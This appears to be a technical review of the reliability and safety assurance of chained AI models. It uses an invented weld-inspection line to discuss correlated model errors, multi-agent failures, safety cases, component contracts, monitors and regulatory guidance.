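Guo's assumption about reasoning steps replaces independence with a worst case. For the invented line, the engineers would have to use the grader's 12% error rate on bad crops, even though 90% of the crops are good. With separate limits for the two stages, the bound is 1 − 0.98 × 0.88 = 13.8%, which is safe but nearly three times the true figure. Using the grader's average error rate of 3% would give the right answer here but would not satisfy the theorem's condition.

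Guo also considers chains that combine reasoning with document search. The probability that such a chain of n steps succeeds is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ × qⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵑ⁾, where q is the quality of the search and η is the share of the retrieved information that the model can take in. This bound relies on reasoning errors at successive steps being independent given what came before, and Guo warns that shared prompts and overlapping training data could violate this assumption. Oddly, if η is 1, q disappears from the formula, so even a very poor search would not lower the bound. Because the bound is an upper limit on success, it can show that a chain is too unreliable but not that it is reliable enough.

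The general result by Shin and colleagues makes the fewest assumptions. It allows correlated errors, masking and later inputs that depend on earlier answers. They developed it for chains that produce training data, but the proof also applies to a chain in use. The result is the only one in the table with a separate term for errors in how the parts fit together. Their example is a rule that adds long numbers in blocks and writes the results side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it correctly calculates 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then gives the answer as 33105 instead of 3405. In the weld line, the detector could correctly report a length in pixels that the grader treats as millimetres, and testing the two models separately would not reveal the error.

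To use this result, the engineers have to run the whole chain and record what each stage receives. If they also know which final recommendations were wrong, they can count the chain's failures directly, and the theorem is mainly useful for explaining where those failures come from. Han and colleagues' theorem is harder to apply because it requires controlled inputs to each stage, which they say published literature-review systems don't allow.

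### Passing uncertainty downstream

A detector that passes on only the finds above a cut-off discards information. If it gives a faint line a 30% chance of being a crack and the cut-off is 50%, the weld never reaches the grader. If the detector passes on the 30% estimate instead, the grader can examine the line more closely. If the grader then sees a feature that is ten times as common in real cracks as in false alarms, the odds of a crack rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of 81%.

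This calculation requires a score that is calibrated for this factory's images. The grader must also be able to use the score, which usually means that its developers included such scores in its training. Finally, the new evidence must be independent of the old, given whether the crack is real. If the grader's evidence is only the same dark line that produced the 30%, multiplying the odds counts that line twice, even though the probability should stay near 30%.

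Uncertainty about the crop can also be useful. If the detector flagged every bad crop and a human inspector graded those welds without error, the PFD of the two-stage line would fall from 4.94% to 3.76%. If the detector flagged 80% of the bad crops and no good ones, the PFD would be 4.0%. Sending the same number of finds to the inspector at random would lower it only to 4.7%. Flagging doesn't help with the 2% of bad welds that the detector misses with high confidence, because it reports no uncertainty about them.

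For deciding when to call the inspector, Aksu uses an older result known as Chow's rule. The chain should decide for itself only if the probability that it is right exceeds

1 − (cost of asking a human) / (cost of an error)

If an inspection costs $50 and a missed defect costs $25,000, the threshold is 99.8%. The factory would therefore need scores accurate enough to distinguish 99.7% from 99.9%, and checking that accuracy takes thousands of welds of known condition.

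## What measurements of linked models show

The product rule multiplies the success rates that the stages of a chain achieved in separate tests. It assumes that:

- the stages err independently of each other;
- each stage errs as often in the chain as it did in its own test;
- later stages never repair earlier errors.

Researchers have measured enough linked models to check these assumptions, but they have mostly used language models and have rarely tested a chain as simple as the invented weld line.

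### Damaged evidence in a three-stage chain

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested a chain of three stages. The first decides a case, the second audits the decision and the third, called escalation, deals with any problems. The same language model, GLM-5.2, did all three jobs. The 60 cases came from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Each case had four versions: one intact, one condensed so that it lost details, one missing required items and one with conflicting information added. The test took 720 calls to the model.

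The audit stage produced 141 outputs in the right format on damaged cases and detected the damage in all of them. The escalation stage produced 112 and never recovered from the damage. In 71 of the 180 damaged cases (39%), the chain detected the damage but did not repair it. In 103 of the 180, at least one output was in the wrong format.

In this chain, later stages didn't correct earlier errors, as the product rule assumes. They may have had no way to do so. Rahman didn't test a version in which the escalation stage could look up the missing information or ask a human.

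The assumption about stand-alone error rates was much less accurate. The decision stage succeeded on 51% of the intact cases and none of the damaged ones. Yet its output was in the right format more often on damaged cases (58% to 85%, depending on the damage) than on intact ones (51%), so someone who checked only the format would have thought the chain had improved.

Rahman's counts also allow a rough test of whether the stages fail independently. On intact cases, the three stages succeeded 51%, 52% and 42% of the time. The product rule therefore predicts that all three would succeed on 11% of cases, but they did so on 28% (17 of 60). The stages evidently tended to fail on the same cases, which made the chain more reliable than the rule predicts. However, all the failures on intact cases were format errors, and errors of judgement may overlap less.

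These percentages are not a reliable guide to other systems. Rahman ran the experiment once, with a model that got the format wrong about half the time even on intact evidence. The model also graded its own work. A stage counted as a success only if its output included a positive judgement of validity, so a stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence may have counted as a failure. Rahman gives the audit's detection rate only for damaged cases, so an audit stage that flagged every case, damaged or intact, would also score 141 out of 141.

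### What 150 incidents can show

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 reports of failures in systems in use. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and used 53 anonymized reports from companies. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
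| Retrieval (document search) | 38 | 25% | Search index out of date |
| Generation | 31 | 21% | Invented content after a poor search |
| Tools | 29 | 19% | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration (directing the work) | 28 | 19% | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | 16% | Data changes type between components |

Only the 16% of incidents classed under integration arose between components in the narrow sense. Paul and Nandy use a wider sense, assigning every incident to the boundary between components where it began, so the share is 100% by definition.

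Their selection rules limit what can be concluded from the percentages. They accepted only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI components, so the collection can't show that chains fail more often than single models. Each incident also needed a documented cause and had to have affected users or alerted the staff on call, which excludes failures that nobody has noticed or explained. They didn't count successful runs, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the probability of failure.

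The reports are more useful for showing how failures spread. In 34% of the incidents, a failure grew as it passed through later components. In 51% (Bajaj found 53% among other incidents), the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a different model from the one that encoded the queries. The search then returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. The models still worked as they had in their own tests, but the language model was now getting input that its tests had not covered.

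At least one of Paul and Nandy's accounts can't be right in detail. They describe a threshold of 0.85 that became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programs and then failed an equality test, so the system dropped 23% of its results. But standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both as the same number, so something else caused the failure unless the program compared them as text.

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. They introduced one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran 100 trials of each, with and without various safeguards. They measured how many components the fault reached, what share of simultaneous requests it affected, and how long detection and recovery took. Without safeguards, a fault reached 3.8 components on average. Automatic cut-offs between components reduced this to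 0.4. The tests covered only this system and did not measure how often such faults occur.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The evidence clearly indicates that language models from different suppliers do not make independent errors, so a factory may not get independence by buying each model from a different supplier.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different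 designs.

Such agreement makes any model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an even higher figure. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

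Models can fail on the same question without choosing the same wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested, from 21 suppliers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, there would have been almost no such problems. Even a calculation that allowed for the measured correlation between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. So an assessor who knows how often pairs of models fail together still can't work out how often a large group will.

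With only 17 such problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so somebody should check those 17 problems by hand before relying on the figure.

Some of the overlap in errors comes from the task rather than the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Similarly, in the invented weld line, a crack that hardly shows in the photograph would be hard to detect for any model that relied on the photograph, whoever had trained it.

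In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether mixing models from different suppliers helps. They had 15 models with public weights judge the same true and false claims. They also used two types of probe (a simple classifier) to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

| | Same model family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
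| Correlation of errors, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of errors, second type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both models accept, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims that both models accept, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues attribute only about half of these shared errors to correlation, and the rest to how often each model errs. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A factory choosing a checker should therefore consider the checker's own error rate before its maker.

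All of these studies contradict the assumption that models' errors are independent, but in each study the models all answered the same questions. The stages of a chain do different jobs, so their errors might overlap more or less than the errors in these studies did. The invented factory would have to measure how much the errors of its defect finder and its grader overlap.

### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a web browser. When several agents share a task, they depend on each other's output, much as the stages of a chain do.

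Paul and Nandy cite two studies of how teams of agents fail. In the first, published in 2025, Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of such teams and identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three groups: poor system design, agents that misunderstand or ignore each other, and inadequate checking of the result. In the second, Xie and colleagues planted a single error in a team of agents and found that it led to widespread failure.

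*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task type. The relative failure rates in this table follow from the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Published "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
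| Separate agents, results joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It doesn't mean that separate agents make 17 times as many errors as one agent. They failed only 1.18 times as often. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues took other factors into account, the amplification figure didn't significantly help to predict success.

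Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial research, which agents can divide among themselves, teams with a coordinator completed 63% of the tasks and single agents 35%. On crafting tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the teams completed 28% and single agents 57%. A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so some of this loss may come from each agent reasoning less, rather than from errors passing between agents. Two of the six types of task had only 20 tasks per combination, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

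Teams of agents that checked each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors on average, so later stages can repair earlier mistakes, contrary to the product rule. Rahman's escalation stage never repaired earlier mistakes, perhaps because it had no access to better evidence, whereas these agents could use tools. However, fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks overall.

### Better parts that make a worse chain

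Researchers have known for about ten years that improving one stage of a chain can fail to improve the chain as a whole. It would always help if each stage had a fixed error rate.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a chain of three models that writes captions for photographs. The first model lists what it detects in the photograph, the second turns the list into possible captions without access to the photograph, and the third picks the best caption. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one model at a time, then ran the rest of the chain on the corrected output. Correcting the first model's output improved the system by 18%, the second's by 3% and the third's by 27%. The system's designers had expected to gain more from improving the first model than the third.

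Some corrections made the caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the first model wrongly detected a computer, and the chain produced a caption about a teddy bear on top of a computer. When the list contained only the correct words, the second model rated a teddy bear in glasses as so unlikely that it added a person who wasn't there.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that later models in a chain can learn to compensate for common mistakes in their input. If the detector in the invented weld line usually cut off the ends of cracks, the grader could learn to add a little to every length. A new detector that cropped the cracks correctly would then make the grader overestimate their lengths.

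Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured such a *self-defeating improvement* in a chain for self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one whose average error was 5% lower on their chosen measure, and retrained the models that depended on it. The table gives average precision, where higher is better.

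| Object and type of detector | Original distance model | Improved distance model | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The improved distance model was more accurate at short distances but less accurate at long ones, and most cars in the images were far away. The detector got worse at recognising pedestrians even though Wu and colleagues tested it only on those within 20 metres, where the distances had become more accurate. This happened because it had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose positions were now less accurate. When the detector trained only on near pedestrians, the improved distance model helped.

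Chance could explain part of the small losses for cars, but it is less likely to explain the seven-point drop for pedestrians. The last column matters even more to an assessor. The same type of detector scored 40 or 68 on cars depending on the distances it received, so no single score describes it independently of the model upstream.

Newer systems show hints of the same effect. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a team of Anthropic models completed 42% of its web-search tasks with a weaker model as coordinator, but 32% with a stronger one. With at most 100 tasks per team, the difference could be due to chance, and mixed teams of this kind did worse with OpenAI and Google models. Paul and Nandy also cite a 2025 study by Chen, Davis and colleagues, which found that choosing the best model for each component separately does not give the best system.

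### Repeated runs and newer models

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may always fail on the same fifth of them, or it may have a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish the two by running each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

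They average this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect consistency score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 with five runs per task, but would approach 0 with many more runs.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. All of them had low consistency, even with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

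In a chain, failures that vary from run to run are in some ways easier to deal with than fixed blind spots. They are less likely to coincide with another stage's failures, so the product rule fits them better, and a retry may succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define as an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, separate from accuracy. The newer models were substantially more accurate, so their reliability on these tasks improved in the engineering sense of the probability of working without failure.

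Error rates are falling so quickly that a figure from two years ago is no guide to a current model. Even the newest models in these studies are older or less capable than the leading ones of late 2026. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the errors of accurate models overlap more than those of less accurate ones.

Suppose that the error rates of two models each fall from 10% to 2% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of tasks on which both models err then falls from 2.8% to 1.0%. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent would calculate 1% for the old pair and 0.04% for the new one, underestimating the true rate by a factor of about 3 for the old pair and about 25 for the new one.

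## Whether a chain needs special treatment in a safety case

Suppose the invented factory has a sound safety argument for each of the three models in its weld line. Some engineers would combine these arguments in an ordinary safety case for the line, as they would for a valve and a sensor. Others would object that arguments about the separate models prove little about the models once the factory connects them.

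### The case for established methods

Safety engineers start from the accidents a system could cause and work out what each component has to do to prevent them. They have always worked with imperfect components, such as cameras that blur and pressure sensors that drift. They find out how large the errors can be and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. The detector is another imperfect source of input to the grader. Its errors may be odd and hard to predict, which means more testing but not a new kind of safety argument.

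*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure of this kind. An argument about the whole system covers its hazards, backup components, monitoring and human oversight. Arguments about individual models support it, and these use AMLAS when a model has one specific purpose. Links between models would belong in the argument about the system. Habli and colleagues say that traditional safety practices remain relevant to AI, and that AI's complexity makes rigour more important.

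The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to Britain's military aviation community, calls AI conceptually the same as any other approach to developing systems. Engineers must still show, with enough evidence, that the system is as dependable as it needs to be.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, go further, arguing that designers can often make a system safe without showing that its AI is safe. In their example, a car uses AI for smooth cruise control, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. An AI mistake then causes unnecessary braking, a reliability problem that is much easier to accept than a safety problem. The comparison between an upstream model and a sensor is an inference from the methods in these three sources.

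### The case against joining separate arguments

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that good test results for one model don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly. Meaning and information about uncertainty can get lost wherever one component passes data to another. If the detector outputs only "pore, 2 mm", for example, the grader gets no indication that glare hid half the weld. Even a formal proof about a model is useful in practice only once somebody connects it to the system's requirements.

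Evidence about the downstream model may also not apply to the inputs it receives from the upstream model. Engineers can often trace a bad sensor reading through ordinary software by analysing the code, but Adelard considers it infeasible to trace a deficient input through an AI model to its effect on the output. Adelard also expects most surprises to come from rare inputs, which the failure of another component can produce. A grader that has handled thousands of neat crops correctly may therefore behave unexpectedly on the crops it receives when the detector performs badly.

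Common causes of failure are also more likely in a chain of models. The detector and the grader may have learned from the same photographs, whereas a sensor's electronics and the program that reads it have little in common.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can be safe separately and unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which together make the third, forbidden one possible. In the invented factory, suppose that one model can mark a weld as accepted and another can release any vessel whose welds all carry that mark. Together they can ship an uninspected vessel, though neither can do so alone. Spera also finds that 42.6% of 900 public records of AI systems using several tools included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once, so such combinations are common, though most are presumably harmless.

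Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem concerns what components can do together, not how often they fail. It shows that safe components don't always make a safe system, but established methods don't assume that they do. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, proposes calculating everything the combined system can do, which is itself a system-level analysis.

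### Do the two sides disagree in principle?

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, is older than current AI. Each component has a contract stating what its output will be like if its input meets certain conditions. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed such contracts for systems that contain neural networks.

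*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one way to find the conditions. The method divides an autonomous system into a conventional part (the controller and the physical motion) and a perception part (the sensor and the neural network). Engineers analyse the conventional part with existing tools to work out what must be true of the network's estimates for the system to stay safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), on landing aircraft by camera, points out that assumptions derived this way do not account for the actual perception component. Engineers still have to check that the real network meets them.

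This calculation is possible because the part receiving the estimates is conventional. In the invented line, engineers could use it where an ordinary program reads the grader's output. But the detector and the grader are both models, and nobody can calculate which crops the grader will tolerate, so the factory has to find out by testing.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence. Engineers who apply established methods thoroughly would examine the interfaces, test the joined system and look for common causes of failure, and Zheng and colleagues ask for the same things. Their argument rules out combining the failure probabilities from each component's safety case without any evidence about the connections. Analysis of the design can sometimes justify that step for conventional components, but at present it can't for two linked models. A chain's safety case therefore needs joint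 evidence that the cases for the separate models don't contain, though it doesn't need a new kind of argument.

### A failure target for the weld line

The main hazard of the invented line is that a vessel with a dangerous weld defect leaves the factory and bursts in use. Suppose the factory also tests every finished vessel by filling it with water and pressurising it, which makes some defects leak. Its engineers decide that at most 1 in 200 bad welds may leave the factory unrepaired. If the pressure test catches half of the bad welds that the line misses, they can allow the line a PFD of 1%.

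The engineers have to measure the share of bad welds that the pressure test catches using welds that the line missed. If the line misses mainly hairline cracks, and the pressure test catches only a tenth of those rather than half, 90 in every 10,000 bad welds will leave the factory instead of 50. Engineers can make the same mistake with two conventional safeguards.

The detector from the earlier example misses 0.5% of bad welds in clean images, but many more in poor light or under primer. The engineers therefore limit the claim to clean images of bare steel and send all other welds to human inspectors. They then divide the allowed failures among the possible causes:

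| Cause of failure | Allowed per 10,000 bad welds |
|---|---|
| Detector misses the defect | 60 |
| Grader rates a detected defect as harmless | 25 |
| Written recommendation omits or reverses the repair decision | 5 |
| Weld is outside the tested conditions and nobody notices | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

As before, the engineers can add the numbers without assuming independence, but they must count the grader's failures on the crops that the detector gives it. An ordinary program makes the repair decision directly from the grade, to keep the third number low.

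Component tests alone would miss the fourth cause. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that ignoring use outside the intended scope can lead to overestimating safety. The engineers assume that the line fails on every weld outside that scope, so the checks on lighting and coating must miss no more than 1 bad weld in 1,000.

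### What each stage can assume about its input

Zheng and colleagues list what a contract between a model and the next component should specify. For the message from the detector to the grader, it could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Crack, pore, lack of fusion or unknown, with a definition of each |
| Units and position | Millimetres from the left end of the weld |
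| Identity | Weld number and time of the photograph |
| Uncertainty | A score, and the kinds of weld for which the factory has checked it |
| Origin | Versions of the detector, camera and cropping software |
| No usable answer | "Could not inspect", as distinct from "no defect found" |

The contract also needs limits on how often the input may be poor. Suppose that the grader wrongly dismisses 0.15% of defects in good crops and 3% in bad ones. If s is the share of bad crops, the grader stays within its allowance of 0.25% when

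0.15% × (1 − s) + 3% × s ≤ 0.25%

This gives s ≤ 3.5%, so the detector must crop at least 96.5% of the defects properly. If a new detector cropped 10% of them badly, the grader's error rate would rise to about 0.44%, well over its allowance, even if the new detector missed fewer defects.

Keeping to 3.5% is still no guarantee, because one detector might cut off the ends of cracks while another might include a misleading shadow, and the grader may handle one fault much better than the other. Zheng and colleagues say that such specifications document assumptions and intentions but are not guarantees by themselves. Contracts help engineers find mismatches early and decide what to retest, but the factory also has to test the models together.

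### Testing the joined line

In the joint test, the factory runs the complete line on bad welds as they occur, with the final camera, software and settings, and checks every weld by X-ray. Human inspectors make the real decisions until the test is over. The factory records what each stage received and produced, so it can see where each failure began.

Testing 299 bad welds without a miss would support the 1% claim at 95% confidence, but this line would probably miss at least one. The detector misses 0.5% of bad welds, so the line would have only a 22% chance of passing even if the later stages were perfect. If the factory decides in advance to test 1,693 bad welds and allow up to ten misses, a pass would support the claim at the same confidence, and the chance of passing rises to 77%. At 3.5 suitable bad welds a day, the short test takes 12 weeks and the long one about 16 months. Improving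 the detector first might be quicker.

The allowances for the separate stages are design targets, and the factory doesn't have to prove each of them with 95% confidence. The joint test directly supports the claim about the line. If the line fails, the factory can use the records to find which stage exceeded its allowance.

The engineers should also create faults on purpose, for instance by smearing the lens or sending the grader an empty crop, and check that the next stage reports a problem. These trials don't count towards the PFD.

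Once the line has passed, the factory can treat it as one component in the safety case for the vessels. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of this step, in which an AI system and its safeguards become a component at the next level up. In Dong and colleagues' notation, a *sub-case* repeats a claim supported elsewhere in the argument. When the engineers reuse the claim about the line, they have to keep its conditions, including the restriction to clean images of bare steel.

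### Looking for shared causes

If the detector, the grader and the written recommendation each stay within their allowances, errors that they share can't push the line above 1%, because the total already counts every failure separately. Shared causes matter where the safety case relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. The invented factory has at least three such pairs:

- **The line and the pressure test.** Both may miss hairline cracks, so the factory has to measure the pressure test on welds that the line missed.
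- **The detector and the human inspectors.** If the inspectors look at the same photographs, they may miss the same cracks. They should examine the weld itself.
- **The line and the X-ray that judges it.** X-rays can miss a crack that lies at an unfavourable angle to the beam. The factory could check a sample with ultrasound.

The engineers should also look for shared causes in development. Two models may come from the same base model, or their developers may have used labels from the same inspectors. A misunderstanding in the requirements can affect every model and the tests. If nobody told the developers or the testers that a certain kind of surface mark needs repair, the line will leave those marks unrepaired and still pass its tests.

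### When a stage is unsure

A stage that can't do its job must report the failure to the next one. In the invented line, a blurred photograph must not produce an empty list of defects, because the grader would treat the weld as sound. The safest rule is to send any weld without a complete, valid result to an inspector. Railway signals similarly change to "stop" when the system detects a fault.

Winther and Fredriksen describe an arrangement, known as a *safety bag*, in which a monitor can take control from an AI component and give it to an older, proven system. They list three claims that the designers must support. Adapted to the weld line, with human inspectors as the proven system, these are:

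1. The monitor notices that the line is outside its tested conditions before anyone acts on the result.
2. The inspectors can judge the welds they receive, in the time available.
3. Neither the line nor the monitor makes the inspectors worse at their job.

The second claim may fail simply because the inspectors have too many welds to check. If 300 of the day's 1,000 welds normally go to them, the factory can plan for that. But if a lamp breaks and all 1,000 go to them, they will have to hurry, so the line should stop instead. The third claim could fail if the inspectors see the detector's verdict first and simply agree with it. Adelard describes such overreliance on AI as a widely recognised problem.

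### Monitors between and after the models

Adelard divides automatic monitors into three types:

| Monitor | What it could check in the weld line | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Brightness, camera focus, record of primer | May not recognise unfamiliar inputs |
| Health | The detector's confidence in its result | Usually depends on the model it checks |
| Behaviour | Whether grades and recommendations stay within set limits | Can't identify every wrong answer |

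Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data. Controlling the environment is easier. For example, a program may not reliably detect poor lighting in a photograph, but a factory can install more lamps and a light meter.

The system should operate only in conditions where it is safe and where tests have shown that the AI works. For example, if a monitor sends every dark photograph to an inspector, the line is less useful in poor light but remains safe.

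Ordinary code can check an output if the safe answers lie within a simple range, or if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Adelard gives the example of an AI that proposes designs that engineers then test in simulation. Even if most of the designs are bad, the AI is useful as long as the simulation identifies a good one.

In the invented line, a program can check that every weld has a result, that the recommendation matches the grade, and that the proposed grinding leaves enough metal. It can't check a result of "no defect found" without finding cracks in photographs itself, and if it could do that reliably, the factory wouldn't need the detector. Simple checks are therefore most useful at the end of this chain, but the detector at the start has the largest allowance for failures.

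Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) accounts for this difference when grading risk. For an AI component whose failure would significantly affect safety functions, it rates the risk as medium if conventional monitors can detect the failures and high if they can't. A plausible but wrong answer belongs in the high-risk group. The grading omits failure frequency, because Adelard considers it hard to determine for AI.

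*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a *guard*, a conventional program that checks an AI system's proposed actions against a model of the surroundings. Engineers can thoroughly verify the guard. But in a self-driving car, an AI perception system usually builds that model, so if the perception system overlooks a pedestrian, the guard will let the car drive on. The program that compares the weld recommendation with the grade has the same weakness. Even without bugs, it won't stop a bad weld that the grader rated as harmless.

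A better guard has its own source of information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which can use radar and a simple calculation of the car's motion. They consider strong assurance feasible within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The drawback is that the car will sometimes brake unnecessarily or harshly, which could cause a rear-end collision. In the invented factory, the pressure test is the closest equivalent because it doesn't use the photographs.

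### A second AI model as a checker

Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour may be too complex for a conventional monitor, so that only another AI system can check it. How much credit should the safety case give such a checker?

Suppose the factory adds a second detector, which misses 2% of bad welds in its own test. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would miss only 0.01% of bad welds (0.5% × 2%). But models often fail on the same cases, so the factory has to test the second detector on the welds that the first one missed. A test of 1,693 bad welds would yield about eight of these. If the second detector caught five of the eight, the factory could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 29% of the welds the first one misses. Taking the first detector's miss rate as known, both detectors would then miss at most about 0.36% of bad welds, which is about 35 times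 the 0.01% calculated by assuming independence.

Without such data, the only safe assumption is that the second detector catches none of the first one's misses. The factory could still use the second detector to find problems, but the safety case should keep the PFD for this stage at 0.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but it is difficult to show that diversity helps a particular system, and by how much. Adelard says that developers may get some diversity by training on different subsets of the data or in a different order, but that the effect is unpredictable and they would have to test each version. Training this way would also do little about wrong labels or missing requirements. In the weld line, a checker that used ultrasound would probably add more than another model that used the same photograph.

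A checker can also have a more modest role. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main AI classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second AI with a simpler model detects an unidentified obstruction and makes the car change lanes, so the emergency brakes don't have to act. The safety argument relies on the brakes, and the second AI only has to reduce how often the car needs them. The factory could use its second detector similarly, to send doubtful welds for repair before the pressure test.

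### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

The monitors, message checks and repair-decision program are all ordinary software, and proving properties of such software became much easier in 2026. Language models can now write the proofs, which used to take specialists years, and a computer then checks them.

The invented factory could now reasonably ask for a proof that no weld graded above the repair limit ever gets the recommendation "leave alone", and that a missing result always sends the weld to an inspector. These proofs would cover only the code around the models, because the models have no complete specification to check them against. Proofs now take less work, which is another reason to give simple decisions to ordinary code.

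### What regulators say about linked models

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, commissioned both Adelard reports, but they are a consultancy's advice, not the regulator's guidance. Adelard recommends justifying the whole system, including people and connected equipment, before concentrating on the AI component. It asks developers to look for mismatches at the boundaries between systems, including technical mismatches and differences in how each side interprets the data. Its list of system elements includes several AI models used together as specialists for different situations or as voters on the same question, but doesn't mention models linked in a chain. Adelard's route map describes current AI standards as too immature to be a solid foundation for assessing such systems.

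The Military Aviation Authority asks for clear performance targets for AI components. Developers must show that the components meet these targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and suggests conventional safety monitors to limit what the system can do. Its notice does not cover cases where one AI component feeds another.

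The notice lists the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems among the guidance to consider. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019), the first release of those objectives, planned three levels: single computations, the architecture that combines them, and the complete system. A chain of models would belong at the architecture level, but this release has objectives only for single computations and leaves the other two levels as placeholders.

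For road vehicles, the assumptions a supplier states for a safety element out of context under ISO 26262 resemble a contract between two models. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in more detail, but the worked example by Hawkins follows a single road-sign model, so it doesn't show how a carmaker should argue that two linked models are safe.
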